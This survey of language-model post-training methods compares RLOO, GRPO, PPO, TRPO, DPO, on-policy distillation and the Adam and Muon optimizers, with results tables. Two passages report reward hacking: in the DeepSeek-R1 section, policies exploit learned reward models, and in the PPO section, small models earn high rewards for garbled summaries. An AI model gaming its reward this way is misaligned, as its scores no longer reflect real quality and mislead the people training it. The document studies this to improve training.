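Lambert's verdict applies less to DPO as a stage before RL. Ai2's best reasoning model went through DPO, and the one direct test supports keeping the stage. Leading laboratories may have dropped it because their SFT models leave less for DPO to improve, because long RL runs erase its benefits, or because another stage takes staff time. A lack of stronger models to learn from is a less likely reason, since delta learning worked with two models no better than the student.

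## GRPO and reasoning models: the return to reinforcement learning

In February 2024, two research groups published much simpler ways to run RL. DPO kept spreading anyway, and later that year Meta and Ai2 released Llama 3 and Tülu 3, both trained with a DPO stage. RL returned to the center of post-training in 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek showed that a model could learn to solve hard problems by trial and error while a program checked its answers.

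### REINFORCE as a simpler PPO

PPO's difficulty had led many people to look for methods without RL. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues at Cohere, 2024) argued that they should have looked for an easier RL algorithm first. In the paper's view, PPO's safeguards address a problem that language models rarely have. A policy for a game or a robot often starts out random, so its updates are noisy and a bad update can ruin the policy. A language model after SFT already puts most of its probability on a few sensible tokens at each step.

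They tested this by changing or removing parts of PPO. The setting $\lambda$ controls how far PPO relies on its value model. At $\lambda=0$, PPO scores a token by how much the predicted reward changes right after it. At $\lambda=1$, it uses the reward that the finished response earned, and the value model only supplies a baseline to subtract. Lower settings reduce noise but let the value model's errors into the updates. On a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, the reward rose with every increase in $\lambda$, up to 1. Clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and turning it off did no harm.

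What remains is close to REINFORCE, which treats a whole response as one action. It changes the response's log-probability in proportion to the reward minus a baseline, such as the average of past rewards. The team got better results from REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO), which samples $k$ responses to the same prompt and gives each one the average reward of the others as its baseline:

$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j\neq i}R_j$$

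Neither method needs a value model. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each method's output to a reference response from the dataset.

| Method | Reddit summaries, Pythia | HH-RLHF dialogue, Pythia | HH-RLHF dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four samples | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, two samples | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
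| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

RLOO beat DPO on all three tests, though only narrowly on the last. Plain REINFORCE lost to DPO on both dialogue tests, so sampling several responses per prompt seems to have mattered a good deal. PPO's 32.0% is a poor measure of what PPO can do. Its responses in that test averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with about 60 for RLOO, so the run probably went wrong.

RLOO was easier than PPO but, like other online methods, still much harder than offline DPO.

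### GRPO with a group of four answers

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO in the same month, and the idea is nearly the same as RLOO's. Suppose the policy writes four answers to a math problem, and only the first and last are correct, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 1. GRPO compares each reward with the rest of the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so the answers' advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. Every token in an answer receives that answer's advantage. GRPO then applies PPO's clipped update, which makes the tokens of the two correct answers more likely and those of the two wrong answers less likely. GRPO also includes a penalty for KL divergence from the reference model in the loss, whereas PPO subtracts this penalty from the reward at each token.

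GRPO therefore removes the value model, its separate training, and generalized advantage estimation. It keeps the sampling and clipping, and the original version also keeps the reference model and a learned reward model. DeepSeekMath drops the value model because it is usually about as large as the policy and is hard to train when only the last token receives a reward. Later work on long reasoning added that a model may revise or contradict its early steps, which makes the final reward hard to predict from a partial answer.

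The price is cruder credit. If the second answer contained nine sound steps and one slip in arithmetic, GRPO would push down all ten. It also learns nothing from a group whose answers are all correct or all wrong:

| Rewards in the group | GRPO, correct answers | GRPO, wrong answers | RLOO, correct answers | RLOO, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 1 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.67 | −0.67 |
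| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73 | −0.58 | +1.00 | −0.33 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.33 | −1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 | – | 0 | – |

GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so it makes somewhat larger updates than RLOO on lopsided groups, where the question is very easy or very hard for the policy. DAPO, a common variant, discards groups with identical rewards.

GRPO with 64 samples per question raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH. These gains were useful, but the field kept using DPO.

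### DeepSeek-R1 and rewards from a program

OpenAI's o1 models showed in late 2024 that large-scale RL could greatly improve reasoning, but OpenAI did not publish the method. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gave a detailed public account of how to do it. DeepSeek applied GRPO, without any SFT, to a pretrained model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to putting the reasoning and the answer in the required format.

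This model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the AIME 2024 math competition. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised its score to 86.7%. Its answers grew longer throughout training although it was not rewarded for length, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. After 8,200 of the 10,400 training updates, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy jumped.

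R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English, and the model did poorly on general requests. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek alternated SFT and RL. The first SFT stage used thousands of readable examples of reasoning, and the second added writing and other general tasks.

| Test | R1-Zero | R1: first SFT | R1: reasoning RL | R1: second SFT | R1: final RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
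| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 50.0 | 57.5 | 63.5 | 64.6 | 65.9 |
| IFEval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

Reasoning RL added 15 points on AIME but almost nothing on IFEval. The last stage mixed in general prompts and added 25.5 points on AlpacaEval 2.

For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek computed rewards with a program instead of a learned reward model. The program compared a math answer with the known one, or ran code against test cases. The researchers had seen policies exploit learned reward models during large-scale RL, and retraining those models would have taken more compute and complicated the pipeline. They also left out mathematical proofs, which were too hard to check automatically.

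They kept learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, which a program cannot check, but used them only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 updates. Longer training with these models led to reward hacking. In one run, the helpfulness score kept rising while performance on competitive programming fell. The team used the same algorithm for 10,400 updates with a checkable reward, but trusted a learned reward for only a few hundred.

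### Algorithm, reward or ceiling

A simpler algorithm can't have been enough to bring RL back, because GRPO had been public for eleven months before R1. It wasn't strictly necessary either, since Ai2 used PPO for the verifiable-reward stage of Tülu 3. When DeepSeek compared the two algorithms on MATH with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did much worse than GRPO at the common default of $\lambda=0.95$ but was nearly level with it at $\lambda=1$, the setting that had also worked best at Cohere.

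Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) report a similar result in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 2,000 math problems with each of six RL algorithms, including PPO, GRPO and RLOO. Accuracy on new problems from the same collection differed by only 1.3 points between the best and worst algorithms.

GRPO's main contribution was to make RL easier by removing a model and a sensitive setting. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) attributes its popularity to its efficiency and the success of R1. DPO had similarly benefited from its simplicity and the success of Zephyr.

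Automatic checks made RL easier too, because developers no longer had to collect preference labels or train a reward model. Many later recipes also drop the KL penalty, so they don't need a reference model.

The better reward seems to be the most important change, but probably not the only one that mattered. The Tsinghua team already used unit tests as a reward in April 2024, but its gains from PPO were much smaller than DeepSeek's. DeepSeek combined checkable rewards with a much stronger pretrained model, answers tens of thousands of tokens long, and far more training. It didn't vary these separately, so we can't say how much each contributed.

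R1 also gave people reason to believe that reinforcement learning had a higher performance ceiling than offline DPO, since no offline DPO model had shown a comparable gain from so little human data. But DeepSeek did not publish a DPO run on the same problems, and in Meta's shorter experiments, online DPO had roughly matched GRPO. DeepSeek's training software supported DPO, PPO and GRPO, so it probably didn't choose GRPO for ease of implementation.

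### Sampling, stability and software

Training R1 took 147,000 Nvidia H800 GPU-hours, including 101,000 for R1-Zero. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, it cost $294,000, not counting the pretrained model or earlier experiments. Each update used 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or as many as 17 million tokens at the original length limit. To save time, DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at once and split them across 16 updates, so the later updates used answers from a slightly older version of the model.

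*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan et al., 2025) is the largest public study of these compute requirements and used more than 400,000 GPU-hours at Meta and elsewhere. In a typical run, 64 of the 80 GPUs only generated answers, while the other 16 trained the policy. The study's preferred setup, PipelineRL, updates the generators' weights while they are partway through an answer. This reduces idle time, but a single answer then contains parts from different versions of the policy.

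The generator and the trainer run separately and use different low-level code, so they compute slightly different probabilities for the same token. RL updates depend on the ratio of those probabilities, so small errors can destabilize a run. The remedy is to compute the model's last layer in 32-bit precision in both.

Khatri and colleagues also found that runs tended to collapse when 10–15% of answers hit the length limit. Runs with GSPO, a relative of GRPO, sometimes diverged without warning. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint rescued the 8-billion-parameter model but not a larger one. The clipping limit $\epsilon$ is typically 0.2, but DeepSeek set it to 10 for R1's first RL stage and warns that a lower value can hurt performance and a higher one can cause instability.

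DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering tasks because each evaluation took a long time, and R1 improved little on those tasks.

### Fitting a curve to estimate the ceiling

Khatri and colleagues wanted to predict where an RL run would level off without paying for the whole run. They fitted this curve to the pass rate on 1,000 held-out math problems:

$$R_C=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

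$R_0$ is the starting pass rate and $R_C$ is the pass rate after $C$ GPU-hours. $A$ is the asymptote, the pass rate the curve approaches with unlimited compute, which corresponds closely to a performance ceiling. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed to reach half the total gain, and $B$ controls how steeply the curve rises. $B$ and $C_{\text{mid}}$ describe efficiency, so a method can improve quickly and still level off at a low $A$.

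For an 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the run's progress up to 100,000. The choice of formula matters, because a power law fitted to the same data gave an asymptote of 1.0, a perfect score, while the run was leveling off near 0.65. Three repeated runs of a smaller configuration varied by up to 0.015 in $A$, so the team treats differences below 0.02 as noise.

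Some choices clearly raised the asymptote of their recipe, ScaleRL:

| Configuration | $A$ | $C_{\text{mid}}$ in GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Answers of up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Batch size of 2,048 instead of 768 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Larger model (Llama 4 Scout) | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Longer answers and larger batches raise the performance ceiling but slow progress toward it. The next table shows this effect for answer length, using the fitted values and an assumed starting pass rate of 0.40.

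| GPU-hours | Up to 14,000 tokens | Up to 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.565 | 0.443 |
| 10,000 | 0.596 | 0.509 |
| 20,000 | 0.606 | 0.583 |
| 50,000 | 0.609 | 0.631 |
| 100,000 | 0.610 | 0.641 |

The curves cross at about 28,000 GPU-hours. A team that stopped at 10,000 would see the configuration with the lower ceiling ahead by almost nine points. Smaller batches also did better early and worse later. People suspect the same pattern between DPO and RL, although these comparisons are all between RL configurations.

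Adding 32-bit precision to the team's early recipe raised the asymptote from 0.52 to 0.61. Two newer losses, GSPO and CISPO, had asymptotes well above DAPO's. Different ways of normalizing advantages gave similar results. The paper's summary lists loss averaging, problem order and length penalties among the choices that mainly affect efficiency.

The division between choices that change the asymptote and those that affect only efficiency is not strict. Dropping problems the model had mastered raised the asymptote in one experiment, although the abstract lists such curricula as affecting only efficiency. The main text reports similar asymptotes for PipelineRL and the older way of scheduling sampling and training, but according to an appendix, the choice between them shifts the asymptote.

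When the researchers removed one part of the complete recipe at a time, every version ended within 0.02 of the same asymptote, even those that went back to DAPO's loss or to lower precision. A change that raises the ceiling of a weak recipe may therefore only fix a problem that another part of a good recipe already fixes. DAPO's asymptote changed with its clipping limit.

Popular recipes fell behind with more compute. The standard GRPO recipe became unstable after 6,000 GPU-hours, and ScaleRL finished above it and three other published recipes. ScaleRL's loss, CISPO, is not especially complicated. It is essentially REINFORCE with a cap on how much weight a stale sample can receive, so this very demanding system is still built around the old algorithm that Ahmadian and colleagues favored. Li's small 2026 comparison had given the opposite impression of CISPO.

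Khatri and colleagues didn't fit a curve to DPO, and nearly all their runs were on math, so they can't settle whether DPO's ceiling is lower. Few universities could repeat their ceiling measurements, because even the shortest tests used 3,500 GPU-hours each. That is more than 40 times as many as Tülu 3's DPO run used at the same model size, though Khatri and colleagues had newer hardware.

### Whether RL extends what a model can do

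The asymptote describes how often a model succeeds on one attempt. Yue and colleagues instead asked whether RL lets a model solve problems it could not solve before. They used pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts.

The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose a base model (one with only pretraining) solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After RL, it solves one of them 90% of the time and the other never. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 5% to 45%. With 100 attempts, the base model solves each problem with probability $1-0.95^{100}$, or about 99%, while the RL model still solves only one of the two.

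Yue and colleagues found that RL models did better in math, programming and visual reasoning with one attempt per problem ($k=1$), but base models overtook them at large $k$. On one math benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its RL version by about 9 points at $k=128$. In one of their own RL runs, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256 fell. On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the RL model could. They concluded that RL makes a model better at finding solutions already within its reach.

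One objection is that a base model given hundreds of attempts may reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts an attempt as a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct. By that measure, a 32-billion-parameter RL model beat its base model at every $k$ up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had checked some of the hardest problems by hand and found that the base model produced valid reasoning for most of them, but their AIME check covered only six or seven problems per model. Guessing is also unlikely to explain their programming results, because a program has to pass every test.

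Another objection is that the RL runs were too short. Khatri and colleagues cite ProRL, which trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours and reported solution strategies beyond the base model's. One of the programming models that Yue and colleagues tested had received 832 updates, compared with R1-Zero's 10,400, and they leave open whether more RL would change the result. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) takes the opposite side from Yue and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues take a middle position in their survey of post-training. They write that RL often improves behavior a model can already produce, but that stronger guidance during training can make hard-to-reach reasoning attainable.

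Even if Yue and colleagues are right about the models they tested, RL could still have a high ceiling in practice, because most users see one answer and have no program to pick the best of 256. In the paper's comparison of six algorithms, the trained models' single-attempt accuracy was more than 40 points below the base model's pass@256, which left plenty of room for single-attempt accuracy to improve.

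They also found that one method, SFT on reasoning written by R1, did widen a model's range. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's pass@k at every $k$. This method, called distillation, is as easy to run as any other SFT, but somebody has to train the stronger teacher first.

### Training specialists and combining them

By 2026, several developers were using RL to train the teachers and distillation to combine them. DeepSeek moved to this approach between V3.2 and V4. According to Lambert and Timbers, for V3.2, from December 2025, DeepSeek trained six specialists with RL, ran SFT on their outputs and finished with one GRPO run on mixed tasks. For V4, from April 2026, it trained more than ten specialists and merged them by multi-teacher on-policy distillation.

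Xiaomi had introduced that method in January. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes three stages: SFT, training a teacher for each domain, and distillation into one student. The student writes its own responses, and the teacher for that domain scores every token. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes the method as a one-line change to GRPO, which replaces the group comparison with

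$$A_t=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(y_t)}$$

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5, the advantage is +0.59 when the teacher gives it 0.9 and −1.61 when the teacher gives it 0.1. Each token gets its own correction, so a long answer gets thousands, whereas GRPO gives the whole answer a single score. The student also learns from its own text, so the training covers the mistakes it actually makes, unlike SFT on a teacher's answers.

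Lambert and Timbers suggest technical and organizational reasons for the change. Mixing math, programming and agent tasks in one RL run eventually forces trade-offs between them, while RL in a single domain is well understood. Separate teams can also work on separate specialists at the same time, another kind of ease that matters mainly to large organizations.

Developers differ on the details. Nvidia put Nemotron 3 Ultra, from June 2026, through two rounds with more than ten teachers and refreshed the teachers in between. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 compares the teacher's and student's probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, which follows the teacher more faithfully than scoring only the token that the student chose. *Micius-Flash* (2026), a November model with four teachers, keeps the teacher's 32 most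 likely tokens and groups the rest together. Variants are multiplying, as they did for DPO. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), also from November, cites at least five other papers on combining several teachers.

Other developers still build their models around RL alone or combine their specialists differently. GLM-5 went through separate RL stages for reasoning, agent tasks and general use. Kimi K2.5 was trained with RL on text and images jointly. MAI-Thinking-1 came from merging three RL specialists through SFT, followed by a final round of RL.

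On-policy distillation also has a performance ceiling, because a student trained only to imitate its teachers isn't rewarded for surpassing them. Xiaomi's later MiMo-V2.5 therefore adds a reward for correct outcomes to the teacher's score, so the student can keep improving where its teacher is wrong.

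## PPO as the simple replacement for TRPO

PPO takes more work to implement than DPO, but OpenAI introduced it in 2017 as a simpler substitute for trust region policy optimization (TRPO). John Schulman, the first author of both the PPO and TRPO papers, had published TRPO, also an RL algorithm, with colleagues at Berkeley two years earlier. PPO soon became far more popular than TRPO, so this earlier case, like DPO's, raises the question of whether researchers gave up performance for convenience.

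### What TRPO computes

An RL algorithm uses a batch of the policy's own actions to estimate which changes to the policy would raise the reward. The estimate is reliable only for small changes, because a policy that acts differently soon reaches situations that the batch doesn't cover. Updates that are too small make training slow, but updates that are too large can make the policy collapse, and the next batch of data then comes from the collapsed policy.

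Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved a lower bound on the new policy's performance. The bound is the performance that the batch predicts minus a penalty, which grows with the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any situation. An algorithm that maximized this bound would never make the policy worse, but it would hardly change the policy either. If each time step's reward counts 1% less than the one before, a common setting, the penalty's coefficient is nearly 40,000 times the largest advantage. TRPO therefore drops the penalty and limits the average KL divergence instead:

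$$\max_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\rho_t A_t\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{old}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)\big]\le\delta$$

Here $\rho_t$ is the same probability ratio as in PPO, and $A_t$ is the advantage. The team set $\delta$ to 0.01 in its robot simulations. If a policy has two equally likely actions, it can raise the probability of one from 0.50 to about 0.57 before the divergence reaches 0.01.

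An ordinary optimizer follows the gradient and has no way to enforce such a limit, so TRPO needs a special update. It first computes the gradient $g$ of the objective. It then looks for the direction $s$ that gives the most improvement for a given KL divergence, by solving

$$As=g$$

where $A$, the Fisher information matrix, describes how fast the divergence grows as the parameters change. Next, it works out how far it can move in that direction before reaching $\delta$. These calculations are approximate, so TRPO finishes with a line search, which shortens the step until the objective improves and the actual divergence is within the limit. Without this check, the algorithm occasionally took a step large enough to ruin the policy.

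The equation is awkward to solve because $A$ has a row and a column for every parameter. Even for the 33,500-parameter network that Schulman and colleagues used for Atari games, $A$ has 1.1 billion entries. They avoided storing it by using the conjugate gradient method, which needs only products of $A$ with vectors. Ten such products per update were enough, but each takes about as much computation as a gradient, so together they would have made up over 90% of the total. Schulman and colleagues reduced this to about the computation of one gradient by using only a tenth of the batch for the products.

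TRPO was therefore not necessarily slow, but its users had to write and debug the matrix products, the solver and the line search, none of which ordinary neural-network training requires.

### What PPO changed

The PPO paper described TRPO as "relatively complicated" and noted that it does not work with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, or with a policy and value model that share parameters. Schulman and colleagues wanted an algorithm that matched TRPO's reliability and data efficiency but needed only gradients. They achieved this with the clipped objective. Any standard optimizer can maximize it, and adding it to a basic RL program takes a few lines of code.

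Clipping takes less computation than TRPO's KL constraint, but it also limits updates differently. Suppose PPO uses $\epsilon=0.2$ and TRPO uses a KL limit of 0.01. For an action with a probability of 0.50, PPO stops rewarding increases beyond 0.60, and TRPO allows a similar increase, to about 0.57. For an action with a probability of 0.01, PPO stops rewarding increases beyond 0.012, while TRPO allows about 0.031. Clipping also doesn't guarantee that the policy stays within the clipping range. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) points out that an action outside the range can stop contributing to the gradient, so it no longer helps pull the policy back. PPO may therefore need other safeguards, such as stopping an update early.

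The PPO paper tested several versions of the objective on seven simulated robotics tasks, with a million time steps of training and three seeds per task. In the scores below, 0 corresponds to a random policy and 1 to the best result on each task.

| How the objective limits each update | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clipped at $\epsilon=0.2$ | 0.82 |
| Clipped at $\epsilon=0.1$ | 0.76 |
| KL penalty adjusted during training, best setting | 0.74 |
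| Constant KL penalty, best setting | 0.72 |
| Clipped at $\epsilon=0.3$ | 0.70 |
| No limit | −0.39 |

PPO with $\epsilon=0.2$ beat TRPO and several other algorithms on almost all the robotics tasks. This is good evidence that PPO learns quickly, but training stopped at a million steps, so the results can't establish which method has the higher ceiling. Schulman and colleagues had chosen $\epsilon$ using robotics tasks of the same kind, and they left TRPO out of the Atari comparison.

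OpenAI made PPO its default RL algorithm "because of its ease of use and good performance", according to a company blog post that *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) quotes. The Tülu 2 team later gave a similar reason for choosing DPO.

### Nine additions in the code

*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) investigated why PPO outperformed TRPO. OpenAI's public PPO code contained nine features that the standard TRPO code lacked and that the PPO paper mentioned briefly or not at all. For example, the code rescaled rewards, normalized the sensor readings the policy received, set the initial weights in a particular way, lowered the learning rate during training and clipped changes in the value model's predictions. None of these features depends on PPO's clipped objective, so a developer can add nearly all of them to TRPO unchanged.

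The team first tested four of the additions in all 16 combinations, with five seeds and a search over learning rates for each. Reward scaling, the choice of initial weights and the falling learning rate were all necessary for PPO's best results.

They then ran a factorial experiment, training PPO and TRPO both with and without the additions. They also tested PPO with the additions but no clipping. Each score comes from at least 80 trained agents:

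| Algorithm | Walker2d | Hopper | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | 2,791 | 2,043 | 586 |
| TRPO with additions | 3,050 | 2,466 | 1,030 |
| PPO without additions | 2,735 | 2,142 | 674 |
| PPO with additions (standard PPO) | 3,292 | 2,513 | 806 |
| PPO with additions, no clipping | 2,867 | 2,371 | 831 |

Standard PPO led standard TRPO by 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. The additions helped the two algorithms by different amounts, so a fair way to divide the lead is to average their effect over both. By that measure, the additions account for 81% of PPO's lead on Walker2d and 84% on Hopper. On Humanoid, they raised the score by 288 points on average, while switching from TRPO to PPO lowered it by 68, so they account for more than the whole lead.

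A PPO implementation written from the published description would have scored 15% to 17% below standard PPO on each task. That version still roughly matched TRPO on two tasks and beat it on Humanoid, with much less code. So PPO was a simpler algorithm of similar quality, as claimed, but most of its performance advantage came from outside the published algorithm.

Engstrom and colleagues also concluded that PPO doesn't need clipping to perform well. Their results support this on Humanoid and, less clearly, on Hopper, but on Walker2d PPO scored 13% lower without it. The finding seems to conflict with the original paper, where PPO without clipping had a very low score of −0.39. The learning rate, which the original test kept fixed, probably explains the difference. When Engstrom and colleagues tuned PPO without clipping, the best learning rates for the policy were five to eight times lower than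 for standard PPO, so smaller steps can probably provide much of the benefit of clipping.

### Whether TRPO does as well with the same additions

With the additions, TRPO beat PPO by 28% on Humanoid, roughly tied on Hopper and trailed by 7% on Walker2d. Engstrom and colleagues say that the choice between the two has no significant effect when both have the additions or both lack them. This overstates the result, because the confidence intervals on Humanoid and Walker2d don't overlap. It is more accurate to say that neither algorithm was better overall.

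The Humanoid result is the best evidence that researchers lost something by abandoning TRPO, since Humanoid is the most complex of the three tasks. However, the tuning favored TRPO. The team searched for the best combination of additions for TRPO and let $\delta$ change during training, but used OpenAI's standard additions for PPO.

Results from other kinds of tasks favor PPO. In *The Sufficiency of Off-Policyness and Soft Clipping* (2022), TRPO hardly improved on tasks with discrete actions, possibly because the right KL limit differs from task to task. Engstrom and colleagues' searches fit this explanation. The best starting value of $\delta$ ranged from 0.04 to 0.13, but the best $\epsilon$ for standard PPO was 0.2 on all three tasks, and a default that works across tasks makes PPO easier to use.

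*Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) compared TRPO with a form of PPO that encourages varied output, on problems such as generating molecules. PPO learned faster even when both algorithms estimated advantages and trained the value model in the same way. This is direct evidence that the additions don't fully explain PPO's better results, though it concerns learning speed more than final performance.

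TRPO can therefore match PPO on some robotics tasks, but perhaps not in general. None of these experiments used language models or showed that PPO has a lower performance ceiling than TRPO.

### How much the details matter

The largest study of such details is *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues, 2020). The Google team trained more than 250,000 agents on five robotics tasks and varied over 50 design choices. When they made all these choices at random, the agents learned little or nothing.

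One of the most important choices, which papers rarely mention, was to give the last layer of the policy network much smaller initial weights. This raised performance on Humanoid by 66%. The value clipping in OpenAI's code made results worse at every threshold tested. Separate policy and value networks did better on four of the five tasks, so PPO's ability to share parameters between them gave little advantage there.

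The results also somewhat weaken the case against clipping. PPO's loss did best on four tasks and was among the best on the fifth, although TRPO was not one of the alternatives. Andrychowicz and colleagues averaged performance over all of training, so learning faster raised a method's score.

Advice from robotics does not always carry over to language models. Normalizing advantages made little difference in the Google study, but it helped PPO more than any other change in the Tsinghua programming experiments.

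Even OpenAI's own PPO code was inconsistent. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022) lists reported scores of 275, 114 and 409 for three versions on the Atari game Breakout. One of the 37 details is a small constant in the Adam optimizer that the PPO paper never mentions and users could not change through the program's settings.

### PPO for language models

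Language models added further details. Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024), in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, rebuilt OpenAI's early work on summarizing Reddit posts and documented more than 20 of them. Several are easy to get wrong:

- **The end of a response.** Training programs fill out short responses with padding tokens and ignore these when computing the loss. Many people use the token that marks the end of a response as padding too. The program then ignores the real end marker as well, and the model often doesn't learn to stop writing.
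- **Dropout.** With dropout on, the same model gives a token a slightly different probability each time. PPO's ratios are then not 1 at the start of an update, even though the policy hasn't changed, and the KL penalty becomes unreliable. The team therefore turned dropout off, although the PPO paper had counted incompatibility with dropout as a drawback of TRPO.
- **Unfinished responses.** The reward model learns to score a response only at its end marker, so its score for an unfinished response is meaningless. Huang and colleagues gave such responses a fixed score of −1, which also discouraged the policy from writing too much.

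The first mistake happens during SFT, so it can also affect DPO users, while the other two are specific to RL. The team also started the value model as a copy of the reward model, which makes the first updates more accurate. They kept value clipping despite the Google results, perhaps because they were following OpenAI's setup closely.

With these details in place, PPO worked well at the larger sizes without any search over learning rates. In comparisons judged by GPT-3.5, summaries from the best 6.9-billion-parameter model beat human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. Even with correct code, though, two runs with 1-billion-parameter models drifted far from the SFT model and received high rewards for summaries that ran words together without spaces. These summaries beat the human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

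### Easy compared with what

PPO's reputation changed mainly because people began comparing it with methods like DPO instead of TRPO. A robotics researcher in 2017 already had to sample from the policy and often trained a value model, so switching from TRPO to PPO removed the most difficult code and added little. Someone training a chat model in 2023 could avoid sampling, the reward model and the value model by using DPO. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes PPO as simpler than TRPO but "still complicated", and both were already true in 2017.

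PPO's main saving over TRPO for large language models seems to have been in programming effort. Sampling took more than 95% of the time in Ai2's PPO runs. TRPO's inventors estimated that its extra calculations take about as long as computing one gradient, which would have made those runs less than 5% longer. That estimate comes from tiny networks and ignores the extra memory and engineering, and *LLM Post-Training* (2025) says that TRPO's second-order calculations make it less efficient for large language models. DPO saves a great deal of running time as well as programming effort.

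A method can also seem easy because someone else has already solved its problems. People who used OpenAI's code got all nine additions without having to know about them, while those who started from the paper did not get them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that "the implementation is part of the algorithm". DPO had a milder version of this problem in 2023, when many people set the learning rate too high until Zephyr's creators released a working recipe.

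PPO's success is only a limited argument for DPO. PPO simplified TRPO's update but still trained the policy on its own recent actions. Offline DPO does not use this fresh data, which later experiments identified as a major source of online training's advantage. Replacing TRPO with PPO was therefore less likely to lower the performance ceiling than replacing PPO with offline DPO.

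## Adam and the harder optimizers that challenged it

Every method discussed so far, from SFT to PPO, relies on an optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into changes in a model's weights. The usual choice is Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, or AdamW, a version that handles weight decay (a steady pull of the weights toward zero) separately. Adam remained the standard for more than a decade, although researchers kept proposing optimizers intended to speed up training by using more information about the loss. In the Simons Foundation's *How Flatiron Institute Mathematicians Helped Make AI More Efficient* (2026), the researcher Michael Crawshaw calls the result a "giant graveyard of algorithms that nobody uses". But by late 2026, an optimizer called Muon had replaced AdamW for most of the weight matrices in many leading open models.

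### How the updates differ

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its gradient $g_t$ and one of the squared gradient:

$$m_t=\beta_1 m_{t-1}+(1-\beta_1)g_t,\qquad v_t=\beta_2 v_{t-1}+(1-\beta_2)g_t^2$$

Apart from a correction for the first few steps, it then changes the weight by

$$-\eta\,\frac{m_t}{\sqrt{v_t}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a weight's gradient is always 0.01, both $m_t$ and $\sqrt{v_t}$ settle at 0.01, and the weight moves by $\eta$ at each step. A weight whose gradient is always 1 moves just as fast. If the gradient keeps switching between +1 and −1, $m_t$ stays near zero and the weight barely moves.

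Adam treats every weight separately, but most of a language model's weights belong to matrices. Suppose the gradient of a small matrix is

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.9\\0.9&1\end{pmatrix}$$

This gradient combines a strong pattern, in which all four entries change together, with a weak one, in which the diagonal entries rise and the others fall. Their strengths, called singular values, are 1.9 and 0.1. Adam's first step moves all four entries by the same amount, so the weak pattern disappears from the update. Muon sets both singular values to 1, which here moves only the diagonal entries. This helps if the weak pattern is useful, but it can also amplify noise. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) cites research that attributes some of Muon's failures in RL to amplified noise.

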